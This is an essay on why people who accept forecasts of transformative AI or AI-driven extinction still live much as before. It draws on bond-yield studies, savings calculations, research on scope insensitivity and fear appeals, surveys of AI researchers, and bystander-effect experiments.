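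The simplest reading is hard to accept because the combined effects are so large. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or by 2.93 points over all 30 releases. That chance would have had to start at 2.93% or higher, so investors in late 2022 would have had to believe that an extreme outcome was more likely than not within thirty years. The thirty-year real rate was 1.6% at the time. If the releases lowered expected annual growth instead, they lowered it by 1.47 percentage points in total, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally get. Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and think the model's assumptions are implausible.

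An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same date both become worthless if humanity dies out or money stops mattering. If only the chance of such an outcome had changed, both prices would have moved by the same percentage. They did not, at least for longer bonds, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

Other economists have explained the falling yields without supposing that investors became gloomier about growth. Good news about AI may enrich wealthy people, who save much of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. Or investors may think faster growth will make it easier for the American government to pay its debts. But the cost of insuring against an American default hardly moved around these dates, which counts against the debt explanation.

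Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use, moved systematically around the releases. Share prices are more volatile than bond yields, so there may have been an effect too small to detect. But if the releases changed investors' view of the whole economy, it is odd that they had so little visible effect on Nvidia.

### Why believers might not raise interest rates

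Investors may also believe in transformative AI without pushing rates up, because they would struggle to profit from being right. A trader who expects real rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and hope to buy them back more cheaply. If the thirty-year rate rose from 3% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years would lose a quarter of its price. But the trader makes money only if other investors change their minds in time. If everyone dies first, the trader gets nothing despite being right. If growth explodes instead, the trade pays off when extra money hardly matters. The position also costs money every year, and clients may withdraw their funds before it becomes profitable.

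Chow and colleagues think that believers could still gain by borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now, for example on AI safety research. They estimate that if investors are wrong, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. This strategy may suit a rich investor or a foundation, but it is little help to a software engineer with a student loan, since no bank will lend much against the borrower's expectation of a singularity. Bond prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by their wealth, so believers with little money have little influence on rates, even if they are right.

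A different objection is that growth may not make money less useful. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might make films and legal advice almost free while houses near a beach stay as scarce as they are now. Someone who mostly wants such a house would have good reason to save, even if they expected to own far more of everything else. AI might also create things that nobody can buy today, such as an extra fifty years of healthy life, and people would want money for those. Chow and colleagues accept that rates need not rise if new goods keep money as valuable as before, or if people care only about how much they have compared with others. Neither exception applies to extinction, which would still make saving pointless.

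Uncertainty about growth can also lower the real interest rate. Someone who thinks AI might make them rich or might cost them their job could save more to guard against the bad outcome. Chow and colleagues show that, in a simple case, this adds the term −½γ²*v* to the rule, where *v* is the variance of growth. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 11% adds 18 percentage points to the real rate, but a standard deviation of 30 percentage points in growth removes all 18. People are far less uncertain than that about an ordinary year, though perhaps they should be at least that uncertain about a singularity.

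### Saving for a share of the machines

People who expect a transformation may save more if they think their wealth when it happens will determine how well they do afterwards. Maresca models this by assuming that AI takes over all human work and that households receive shares of the AI labour according to their wealth at that time. In the main case, a household that is 10% richer gets a 10% larger share. Every household therefore has a reason to save now, but because they all do, they give up consumption without increasing their shares.

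Interest rates rise in Maresca's model despite all this saving, because a household gets its share of AI labour by owning capital, such as shares in companies, and not by lending money. Borrowers therefore have to pay lenders extra to give up some of their future share. One-year real rates rise to about 10% with Cotra's dates and 16% with those from Metaculus, compared with 3% if wealth makes no difference to the share. Thirty-year rates rise to about 12% in both cases. If people really thought like this, low actual rates would be stronger evidence of disbelief than they are under the basic rule. But households in the model begin by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme, and no real population saves that much.

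A newer paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the paper, yearly growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The main difference is that some households own shares that gain from AI, while others depend on wages and hold mostly safe assets. The second group may become poorer while the economy as a whole gets richer. If these poorer households set the price of safe bonds, a growth explosion can lower the interest rate because they expect hard times. This would fit the falling yields that Andrews and Farboodi found. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had considered unequal gains in their post and thought the effect would be modest, because the people who became rich would own most of the wealth and would stop wanting to save.

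Choosing the model that best matches actual rates would be a mistake, because it would assume what investors believe, which is the question at issue. Who will own the AI, and whether those people also trade government bonds, matters as much as how fast the economy grows, and economists have little evidence on either.

Share prices have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes investors who buy AI shares as insurance. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical household's share of it, leaving that household 25% poorer. AI shares do well in that case, so worried households will pay a lot for them. If investors think a singularity has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost about 27 times their yearly dividends, while other shares cost about 13 times. The gap narrows if the singularity might kill everyone, because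 investors could not use the gains if they were dead.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface and had AI agents produce nearly all the rest. Chen warns there that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, though not the one about share prices. The model shows that fear as well as hope could raise the price of AI shares, but not that it does, because investors who simply expected AI companies to make large profits would also pay high prices. Technology companies' planned spending on data centres is also open to more than one explanation. Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, which infers from this spending that companies expect fast but very uncertain growth. But a company can also build data centres because it expects good profits in an economy that grows no faster than before.

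### Disbelief or inattention

If investors gave a 90% chance to explosive growth or extinction within ten years, and their saving followed the basic rule, long-term real rates would be around 11%. Actual rates are far below that, and investors that confident would have had an obvious trade to make. The most natural explanation is that they don't believe it. They could still believe it if Maresca's newer model is right, but then they would also have to be very worried about their wages.

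Lower probabilities would barely affect interest rates. An investor who saw a 10% chance of explosive growth would ask for 3.4% instead of 3%, and one who saw a 1% risk of extinction within ten years would ask for a tenth of a percentage point more on a ten-year bond. Nobody can separate such small differences from the effects of inflation, pensions and government debt on yields. Yet a 10% chance of a transformation is what Karnofsky meant by "substantial", and a 1% risk of extinction would justify spending much more on safety than governments do. So although low rates are good evidence against the most confident forecasts, they are poor evidence against claim 1.

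It is also possible that most people who buy long-term bonds never think about AI. British pension funds buy inflation-linked bonds because they owe inflation-linked pensions, and would probably keep buying them whatever their managers thought of AI. In an interview recorded in March for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. One explanation is that the people with those expectations own too few bonds to affect the price.

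If bond yields around model releases really do fall when forecasters move their predictions earlier, that is some evidence that investors with a lot of money are paying attention. The evidence comes from only 17 dates, and economists do not yet agree on why those investors bought bonds. A clearer sign that investors expect a near-term singularity would be a rise of several percentage points in long-term real rates that inflation and government borrowing could not explain. But if the investors who set bond prices mostly expect to lose from AI, that rise might never come, even if belief in the singularity were widespread.

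## Why people who accept the prediction live much as before

Most people who accept the prediction still pay into pensions, have children and plan next year's holidays. Much of this is what a sincere believer ought to do, so it isn't good evidence that they don't mean what they say.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, wrote in *Personal AI Planning* (2024) that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He planned for this at work, but at home he still saved for retirement, bought solar panels after looking at historical returns, and raised his children for "the world of the recent past". He reasoned that extremely capable AI would probably leave everyone either rich or dead, and that his savings would make little difference in either case. They would matter most if AI turned out to be only about as transformative as the internet.

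### What a 30% chance does to a pension

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes multiplying normal saving by the chance that transformative AI does not arrive before retirement. Suppose a 55-year-old earns $60,000 a year, will retire in ten years, and would normally save 20% of that income, or $12,000. If this person sees a 30% chance of a singularity before retirement and expects money to be useless afterwards, they would save 70% of the normal amount, or $8,400.

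The post adds that the best amount is probably somewhat higher, and a short calculation agrees. Let *s* be the share of income saved, *q* the chance that the saver will need the money, and *b* the weight of retirement compared with working life. The saver chooses *s* to make this as large as possible:

ln(1 − *s*) + *qb* ln(*s*)

The answer is *s* = *qb* / (1 + *qb*). If *b* is 0.25, someone who expects no singularity saves 20%, and someone with a 30% credence in one saves 14.9%, or about $8,900. The logarithms correspond to a γ of 1 in the interest-rate rule. If γ is 2, so that poverty in old age hurts more, and *b* is reset to keep normal saving at 20%, the person with a 30% credence saves 17.3%, or about $10,400.

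| Chance of a singularity before retirement | Best saving rate if γ is 1 | Best saving rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 7.3% |

A 30% credence therefore justifies a cut of three to five percentage points in the savings rate, which is too small for other people to notice. Even someone who is 90% sure should save a little. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rational retirement plans* explained that reaching retirement with no savings is very bad, especially for people used to spending everything they earn.

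Younger believers have more reason to change. If the 30% chance recurs every ten years, a 35-year-old who will retire at 65 has only a 34% chance of needing the money (0.7³), and the best saving rate falls to between 8% and 13%. The same risk weakens the case for education less. Suppose a degree costs $150,000, including lost wages, and then raises earnings by $20,000 a year for forty years. The graduate can expect about 18 ordinary working years instead of 40, so the degree still adds about $360,000 to expected earnings.

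Some believers think they should save *more*. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* imagined $1,000 of shares growing to $1 million by 2040, when there might be much better things to buy. Others expect to lose their jobs before anything more dramatic happens. However, the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026) found that American workers who worry about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. These workers may already have been short of money, and fear of unemployment is not the same as belief in a singularity, so the finding is weak evidence of how believers behave.

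A few believers act on the prediction. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a personal account on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher working on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) says that none of his colleagues pays more than the minimum into a pension. Several people replied that they still contribute. Someone answering *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving, but was also spending more freely, throwing more parties and moving into a career in AI.

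Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and thinks disaster very likely, made the fullest case for living normally in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He recalled that RAND Corporation employees who worked on nuclear strategy did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live to use them. He didn't think them crazy, given what they knew, but he advised against copying them. He wrote that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for perhaps a month, and that people who have given up their normal future find it hard to admit a mistake. Anyone who takes out a loan due in 2033 must also be ready to repay it then. He added that a person needs far less certainty to speak out about a danger, or to work on it, than to run up debts because of it. People's careers, donations and political choices are therefore better evidence of whether they sincerely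 accept the prediction than whether they have a pension.

### What one person can change

Inaction can make sense for a selfish person who accepts the prediction. Suppose that a career in AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, a figure that nobody could check. If a life is valued at $10 million, the worker's own added chance of survival is worth $10. For a worker who values all four members of their family equally, the benefit is worth $40. People who cared only about their own household would gain more from an extra hour of paid work. But the same career would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today, so people who cared as much about strangers as about themselves would find few better jobs.

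Most people care about strangers, but far less than about their families. They give a little to charity and don't choose careers based on how many lives they could save. Their response to AI is consistent with their response to malaria, which nobody doubts is real and which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. An explanation that applied only to AI would not account for this similarity.

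Uncertainty about dates also limits what a sincere believer can recommend in public. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term. But in *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025), he worried about backing policies that would help only if he was right, and he had so far advocated measures that would be useful whether AI came soon or late. That is sensible, but it means that someone who expects a singularity in three years may ask the government for the same things as someone who expects it in thirty.

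### Deaths by the billion

A person can accept that AI might well kill everyone, care about other people, and still rarely think about the risk. Selfishness and uncertainty don't explain this, but it may be because feelings do not grow in proportion to the size of a disaster, as psychologists have suggested.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1992 study in which the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some read that 2,000 birds died each year, some 20,000, and some 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the average payment by a tenth.

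The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The shoppers also read that the deaths were much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the birds, so all three losses may have seemed small. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when surveys of this kind could affect how much the company owed. The economist Richard Carson, who had worked for Alaska on the same spill, reviewed the field in 1997 and found that in most studies people would pay more to protect more. Other economists reply that the increase is often far too small, though few would now claim that people ignore scale altogether.

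In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, about a similar comparison, that the step to extinction is by far the worst because it also prevents every future generation. Only 23% of participants agreed that the difference between the second and third outcomes was bigger than the difference between the first and second. The share was 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and 77% when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. So most people can see that extinction is especially bad because it prevents future generations, but they tend not to think of this while picturing the victims.

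Some people fail to see that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 80% of humanity. This explains less about their response to AI than it first seems to, because they still think killing 80% would be horrific. Jones's case for spending on AI safety counts only people already alive, so it would be only a fifth weaker if AI killed 80% of them instead of all of them.

*How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), a later series of studies by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. Spread evenly over the century, those risks are about 0.5% and 3.5% per decade. In Jones's model, a 10% risk in a decade justified spending 15.8% of GDP. The public's threshold for reorganising society is therefore,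 if anything, lower than Jones's, but the public mostly doesn't believe the danger is that large or that close.

### Whether worry runs out

Another explanation is that people have a fixed supply of worry, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Climate change researchers call this the "finite pool of worry". It would explain AI's low rank in election polls, since voters were already worried about prices and a war.

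The pandemic was a natural test of the idea that worry is in fixed supply, because it gave almost everyone a new and serious worry at once. If the idea were right, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) compared the answers of 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that it had. Their respondents even rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber (the psychologist most associated with the idea) and colleagues (2023) looked at several countries and also found no trade-off between the two worries, although when people's attention to the pandemic rose, their attention to the climate fell.

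Limited attention fits the evidence about AI better than a limited capacity for worry. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but almost none base their vote on it. Lahlou (2025) goes further in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, arguing that modern societies have too much information to process to deal with long-term dangers from AI, and that AI adds to this overload. The paper offers no measurements to support this. Governments did turn their attention to a pandemic within weeks, though it was already killing people by then.

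### Fear with nothing to do

People may also avoid the subject because it frightens them and they see no way to help. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model of how people respond to frightening messages. They first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they judge whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. If they answer yes to both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. A scarier warning would then make anyone who feels powerless more likely to respond in these ways.

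Later evidence supports only part of this. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages usually worked, changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that told people what to do worked better, but those without such advice did not backfire. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test, counting only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to act on it. In these, a bigger threat changed behaviour only if people had an effective response. Very few experiments qualified, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Most of this research is also about health, where people can often reduce the risk themselves, for example by quitting smoking.

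The truck driver who told the Los Angeles Times that he could do nothing about AI fits Witte's description. So might a doctoral student in *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, who studied machine learning among colleagues who thought his fears were science fiction. He quit and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. But people who feel powerless may be right. Someone who is avoiding a fear and someone who correctly sees that they can't do much will behave alike in private. They should respond differently when someone else offers a remedy, because the second person has no reason to ignore it. Most Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, which suggests that avoidance is not the usual reaction.

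### Believing without feeling

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he had thought for years that AI might cause a catastrophe. Intellectually he considered this a very big deal, but it had not felt real to him. He became more worried when impressive new models arrived, although they were roughly what he had expected.

*No one in my org puts money in their pension* includes a less clear example, because its author was not yet sure what he believed. In the summer of 2018 he was cycling round a London park while listening to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines could destroy humanity. He wondered whether it was true, but it sounded like science fiction. He felt only a vague discomfort and was more worried about sunburn. By February 2023 he woke most mornings with a sense of doom, but he could not tell how much of it came from AI and how much from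 winter and a lack of funding.

Carlsmith objects to this pattern partly on mathematical grounds. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by probability. Suppose someone now gives catastrophe a 10% chance. They are 80% sure that a startling new model will appear within two years, and they know they would then say 20%. If no such model appears, they will say 5%. The average is 17% (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5), so they should say 17% today instead of waiting to be frightened by a model they already expect.

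People may still be able to guess which way their estimates will move. Someone who correctly starts at 17% in this example will probably go up by 3 points and might go down by 12, and the two cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Becoming more alarmed is therefore a sign of earlier error only if the later alarm was both foreseeable and too large for the possible good news to balance.

Carlsmith now trusts his gut scepticism about doom less than he used to. Others might trust theirs more, for the reasons Scott Alexander gave for distrusting clever arguments. But those are reasons to give doom a lower probability. Someone who has already lowered their estimate and still puts it at 20% can't use them to justify behaving as if it were zero.

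Feeling the danger fully may not help either, because someone in distress may do less about AI than someone who merely finds it interesting. The person who was throwing more parties compared short timelines to a terminal diagnosis and said that antidepressants had helped.

One theory is that people can believe a prediction without feeling it because the event seems far away. In *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (2002), Liberman, Sagristano and Trope reported four studies of how people think about the near and distant future. When people imagined a distant event, they sorted the objects involved into fewer and broader categories, and they expected good and bad experiences to be more extreme and less varied. A distant catastrophe may likewise seem vague and simple. John Loeber's essay *Nobody's Thinking Enough About AI* describes how this sense of distance can fade.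 Loeber had spent twelve years becoming a good programmer, and AI's progress became real to him when he saw software do the work he was proud of.

### Telling people that it is close

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether people are calm about AI because it seems far off. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. People given earlier dates were generally no more concerned about losing their jobs and no keener on retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups given a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but did not differ in what they wanted the government to do.

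Oddly, only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount on its own. UC Merced's summary, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), suggests that readers may have found 2060 more credible. If so, the experiment is weak evidence against the theory of distance, since people who don't believe a date won't feel that the event is near. It does show that announcing a close date is not enough to make people worry more. The forecasts concerned jobs, and a forecast of human extinction might have had a different effect.

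People also barely revise their predictions when they hear an expert's. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* describes an experiment in the United States and Japan in which participants read one of two expert estimates, that AI could replace 14% of jobs or that it could replace 47%. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in Japan, someone whose one-year forecast was ten percentage points below the expert's raised it by only about 0.3 points.

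A live event produced a larger change. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies were left largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

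The shift in the median overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

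The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only 89 of about 180 completed both surveys. Their starting median was 50%, ten times what AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, though only the audience was told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey.

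The most interesting answer for the puzzle about action hardly changed after the talk. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and afterwards 96% did. Agreeing takes no effort, and Kestin and Soares did not ask what anyone had done about the risk or planned to do. Because this audience thinks humanity's chances are about even, it would be useful to ask them a year later about their votes, donations and jobs.

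### Researchers who report a high risk

AI researchers' behaviour is harder to explain, because they know the subject and some of them could do something about the risk. In a 2022 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Only about 17% of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. In the larger 2023 survey, the mean answer to the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high figures.

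Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2023 that the field did not behave as if half its members saw such a risk. Most researchers he had in mind had not thought about it much, or saw reasons for both worry and hope and ended up moderately worried. They did not seem confident that AI was far off or would turn out well, but they carried on as though things would go well unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence otherwise. He thought this was partly because they were waiting for others to look alarmed.

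Bensinger blamed a confusion between cautious predictions and cautious decisions, and borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income is cautious if they assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is cautious if they assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. A researcher who declines to predict anything dramatic is cautious as a forecaster, but reckless as an engineer if they then build a powerful system on the assumption that nothing dramatic will happen.

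The strongest reply is that the survey figures may not reflect beliefs. Someone who distrusts abstract arguments can still enter "10" when a survey question requires a number, without holding any settled view that the number describes. The median answer in the 2023 survey changed with the wording of the question, which is consistent with this reply. If the reply is right, many of these researchers belong with the doubters, and there is less of a gap between belief and conduct to explain. But it cannot be right about everyone, because most respondents in 2023 also thought that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority, as a moderately worried person should.

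### Where prudence stops and error begins

The inaction that is justified is mostly in people's private lives. Someone who thinks a near-term singularity is 30% likely has reason to save slightly less for a pension, but most of their reasons for having children or taking a degree are as strong as before. They are also not obliged to devote their life to a problem they can barely affect, unless they already hold themselves to that standard for other problems.

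Neither excuse applies to political support. Suppose our 55-year-old thinks a singularity would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, which makes their own risk 3% within ten years. A $10 billion research programme costs each American about $30. At $10 million per life, the programme is worth $30 to this person if it removes one ten-thousandth of their risk. They don't have to work on it or give up their pension, and since everyone pays, it doesn't matter that one person's contribution is tiny. A believer who is indifferent to such a programme either thinks it would achieve almost nothing or has not connected the 3% risk with their own actions. The second is a mistake, and Carlsmith's account of it is more convincing than the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry.

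Believers who put grocery prices first are not necessarily irrational. They may support the programme but vote on another issue because no candidate offers the programme or because they cannot afford food this month. The case against the researchers in Bensinger's complaint is stronger, because they can choose what to work on and their skills are among the few that safety research is short of. A researcher who really gives catastrophe a 10% chance cannot say, as the truck driver can, that there is nothing for them to do.

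## Why people wait for others to react

Many AI researchers who see a serious risk carry on as usual, and Rob Bensinger thought this was partly because they were waiting for others to look alarmed. A profession can look calm this way even if most of its members are worried, because each person hides their worry, sees everyone else looking calm and concludes that probably nothing is wrong.

The best-known evidence that groups behave like this is a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke streamed in through a wall vent. A psychology textbook from Macmillan says that 75% of those who were alone went to tell the experimenters. Only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires. *Bystander Apathy*, a post on LessWrong, says that when all three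 people in the room were real participants, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups.

The last result is the most striking because nobody in those groups was an actor. If each of the three had behaved as people did when alone, at least one would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%, which means that each person had only about a 15% chance of reporting it.

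Afterwards, people who had stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning and even a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly, according to Latané and Darley (quoted in Grace 2021). Nearly all of them also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. An AI researcher who says that colleagues' calm doesn't influence them may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

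Psychologists usually give two explanations. *Pluralistic ignorance* means that people try to look calm while checking how others react, and so mislead one another. *Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person hopes somebody else will act. Latané and Darley found evidence for the second in a study where people overheard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Everyone who thought they were the only listener got up to help, and 85% did so before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Participants could not see the other listeners, so calm faces cannot have misled them. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* notes that personality and background made little difference to whether people helped.

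The two explanations call for different remedies. If AI researchers suffer from pluralistic ignorance, publishing an anonymous survey of their fears should help. If each of them expects somebody else to deal with the problem, learning that everyone is worried could make them less likely to act.

### Smoke and street fights

Later research suggests that groups respond better when a danger is obvious. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed a large body of studies in which people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when an attacker was present and when helping carried a physical risk, according to a summary in *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* makes a stronger claim about the same review, that the effect does not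 hold in violent emergencies and can even reverse. A likely reason is that violence is hard to mistake for something harmless.

*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, used security-camera footage to study real conflicts instead of staged ones, covering 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim in 91% of them, and the odds of this rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. PsyPost notes that the cameras were in nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and that the study cannot prove what caused people to step in.

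This is good news for victims, and it is consistent with the smoke experiment, because someone in a crowd can still help even if the crowd makes each person less likely to act. On average, 16 bystanders watched each conflict and fewer than four intervened. If each of 16 people independently had only a 15% chance of acting, as people did in the groups of three, at least one would act 93% of the time.

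One bystander may be enough to stop a fight, but a society can't reorganise unless a great many people act. Hundreds of people already work on AI's worst risks, so by Philpot and colleagues' measure, bystanders intervened long ago. AI is also more like smoke than a fight, because informed people still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### Whether anything could serve as an alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He observed that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who would sit in smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He concluded that an alarm mainly creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is ringing, knows that the others know, and so on, so people can leave without looking foolish.

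He argued that no event would do this for AI before the machines themselves arrived. One of his reasons was that experts often fail to see an invention coming, even their own. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Another was that people can dispute what each success in AI shows. When a computer beat the world chess champion, people learned something about AI, but also that chess took less intelligence than they had supposed.

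Yudkowsky also doubted that people who confidently gave distant dates were relying on any real model of progress. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

He offered readers a test of their own motives. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Then imagine that everyone else also puts the chance at 50% and agrees on what people should do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what held you back.

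Katja Grace, who has run several of the surveys of AI experts, objected in *Beyond fire alarms* that real alarms don't work as Yudkowsky supposed. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a smoke alarm was ringing too. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a fire warden's vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in its restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

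Grace thinks people usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange and don't need to wait for a moment when everything becomes clear. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person says yes, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as it learns more. Evidence that people can cite helps because it lets them raise a concern without relying on their own judgement. In 2021 her examples included the median researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and AI's ability to write code.

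She also doubts that people hold back mainly because they are ashamed of fear. She would find it just as hard to leave a silent room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, or to wear a cape in public. If she is right, the pressure is against doing anything unusual, and it could also restrain people who want to take more risks. Groups may not be the ones making the mistake, since people on their own may be too nervous and being with others may correct that.

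Events since then support part of each argument. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has passed several tests once proposed as alarms, and most people did not conclude that human-level AI was close. That fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but he also expected people to stay about as uncertain until very near the end, which looks less accurate. Forecasts now put human-level AI much earlier, the EU has passed a law on AI, and politicians discuss dangers that few of them mentioned in 2017. This is the gradual escalation that Grace described, though it may still be too slow. She said in a footnote that she suspected it would be for AI.

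### When other people's calm is good evidence

Paying attention to other people's reactions is often sensible. If ten people have examined the smoke and gone back to work, there probably isn't a fire. But their calm is much weaker evidence if only one of them looked.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is an even chance that AI is dangerous. An informed person who studies the question is calm 80% of the time if there is no danger and 40% of the time if there is. One calm person therefore halves the reader's odds of danger, from 1:1 to 1:2. Ten calm people who studied the question separately halve the odds ten times, to 1:1,024. If nine of the ten just copied the first person's reaction, the odds stay at 1:2.

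| Who looks calm | Chance of danger the reader should give |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked yet | 50% |
| One person who studied the question | 33% |
| Ten people who studied it separately | 0.1% |
| Ten people in three circles, each copying one member | 11% |
| Ten people, nine of whom copied the first | 33% |
| Ten people who studied it separately but usually hide alarm | 42% |

In the last row, people look calm 98% of the time when there is no danger and 95% of the time when there is, because nearly all of them hide their fears. Their calm is therefore weak evidence of what they found. Someone who mistakes nine people who are copying others for independent judges will estimate the chance of danger at one in a thousand when it should be one in three.

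The same correction applies to alarm. In this example, one alarmed person should raise the reader's estimate to 75%. Ten alarmed people should raise it no further if nine of them are repeating the first, but ten who reached their view separately should make the reader almost certain of danger. Someone at a workshop where everybody expects catastrophe should therefore ask how many of the attendees reached that view on their own, especially if they read the same forum or work for the same few organisations.

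Copying can mislead a group even when every member reasons well. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model in which people decide one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose each person has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and follows it when the evidence on each side is equal. If the first two people act calmly, a third whose own evidence points to danger should still act calmly, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so nobody learns anything more from later choices. The group has a 16% chance of settling on the wrong answer, however many people join it, whereas a hundred people who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong.

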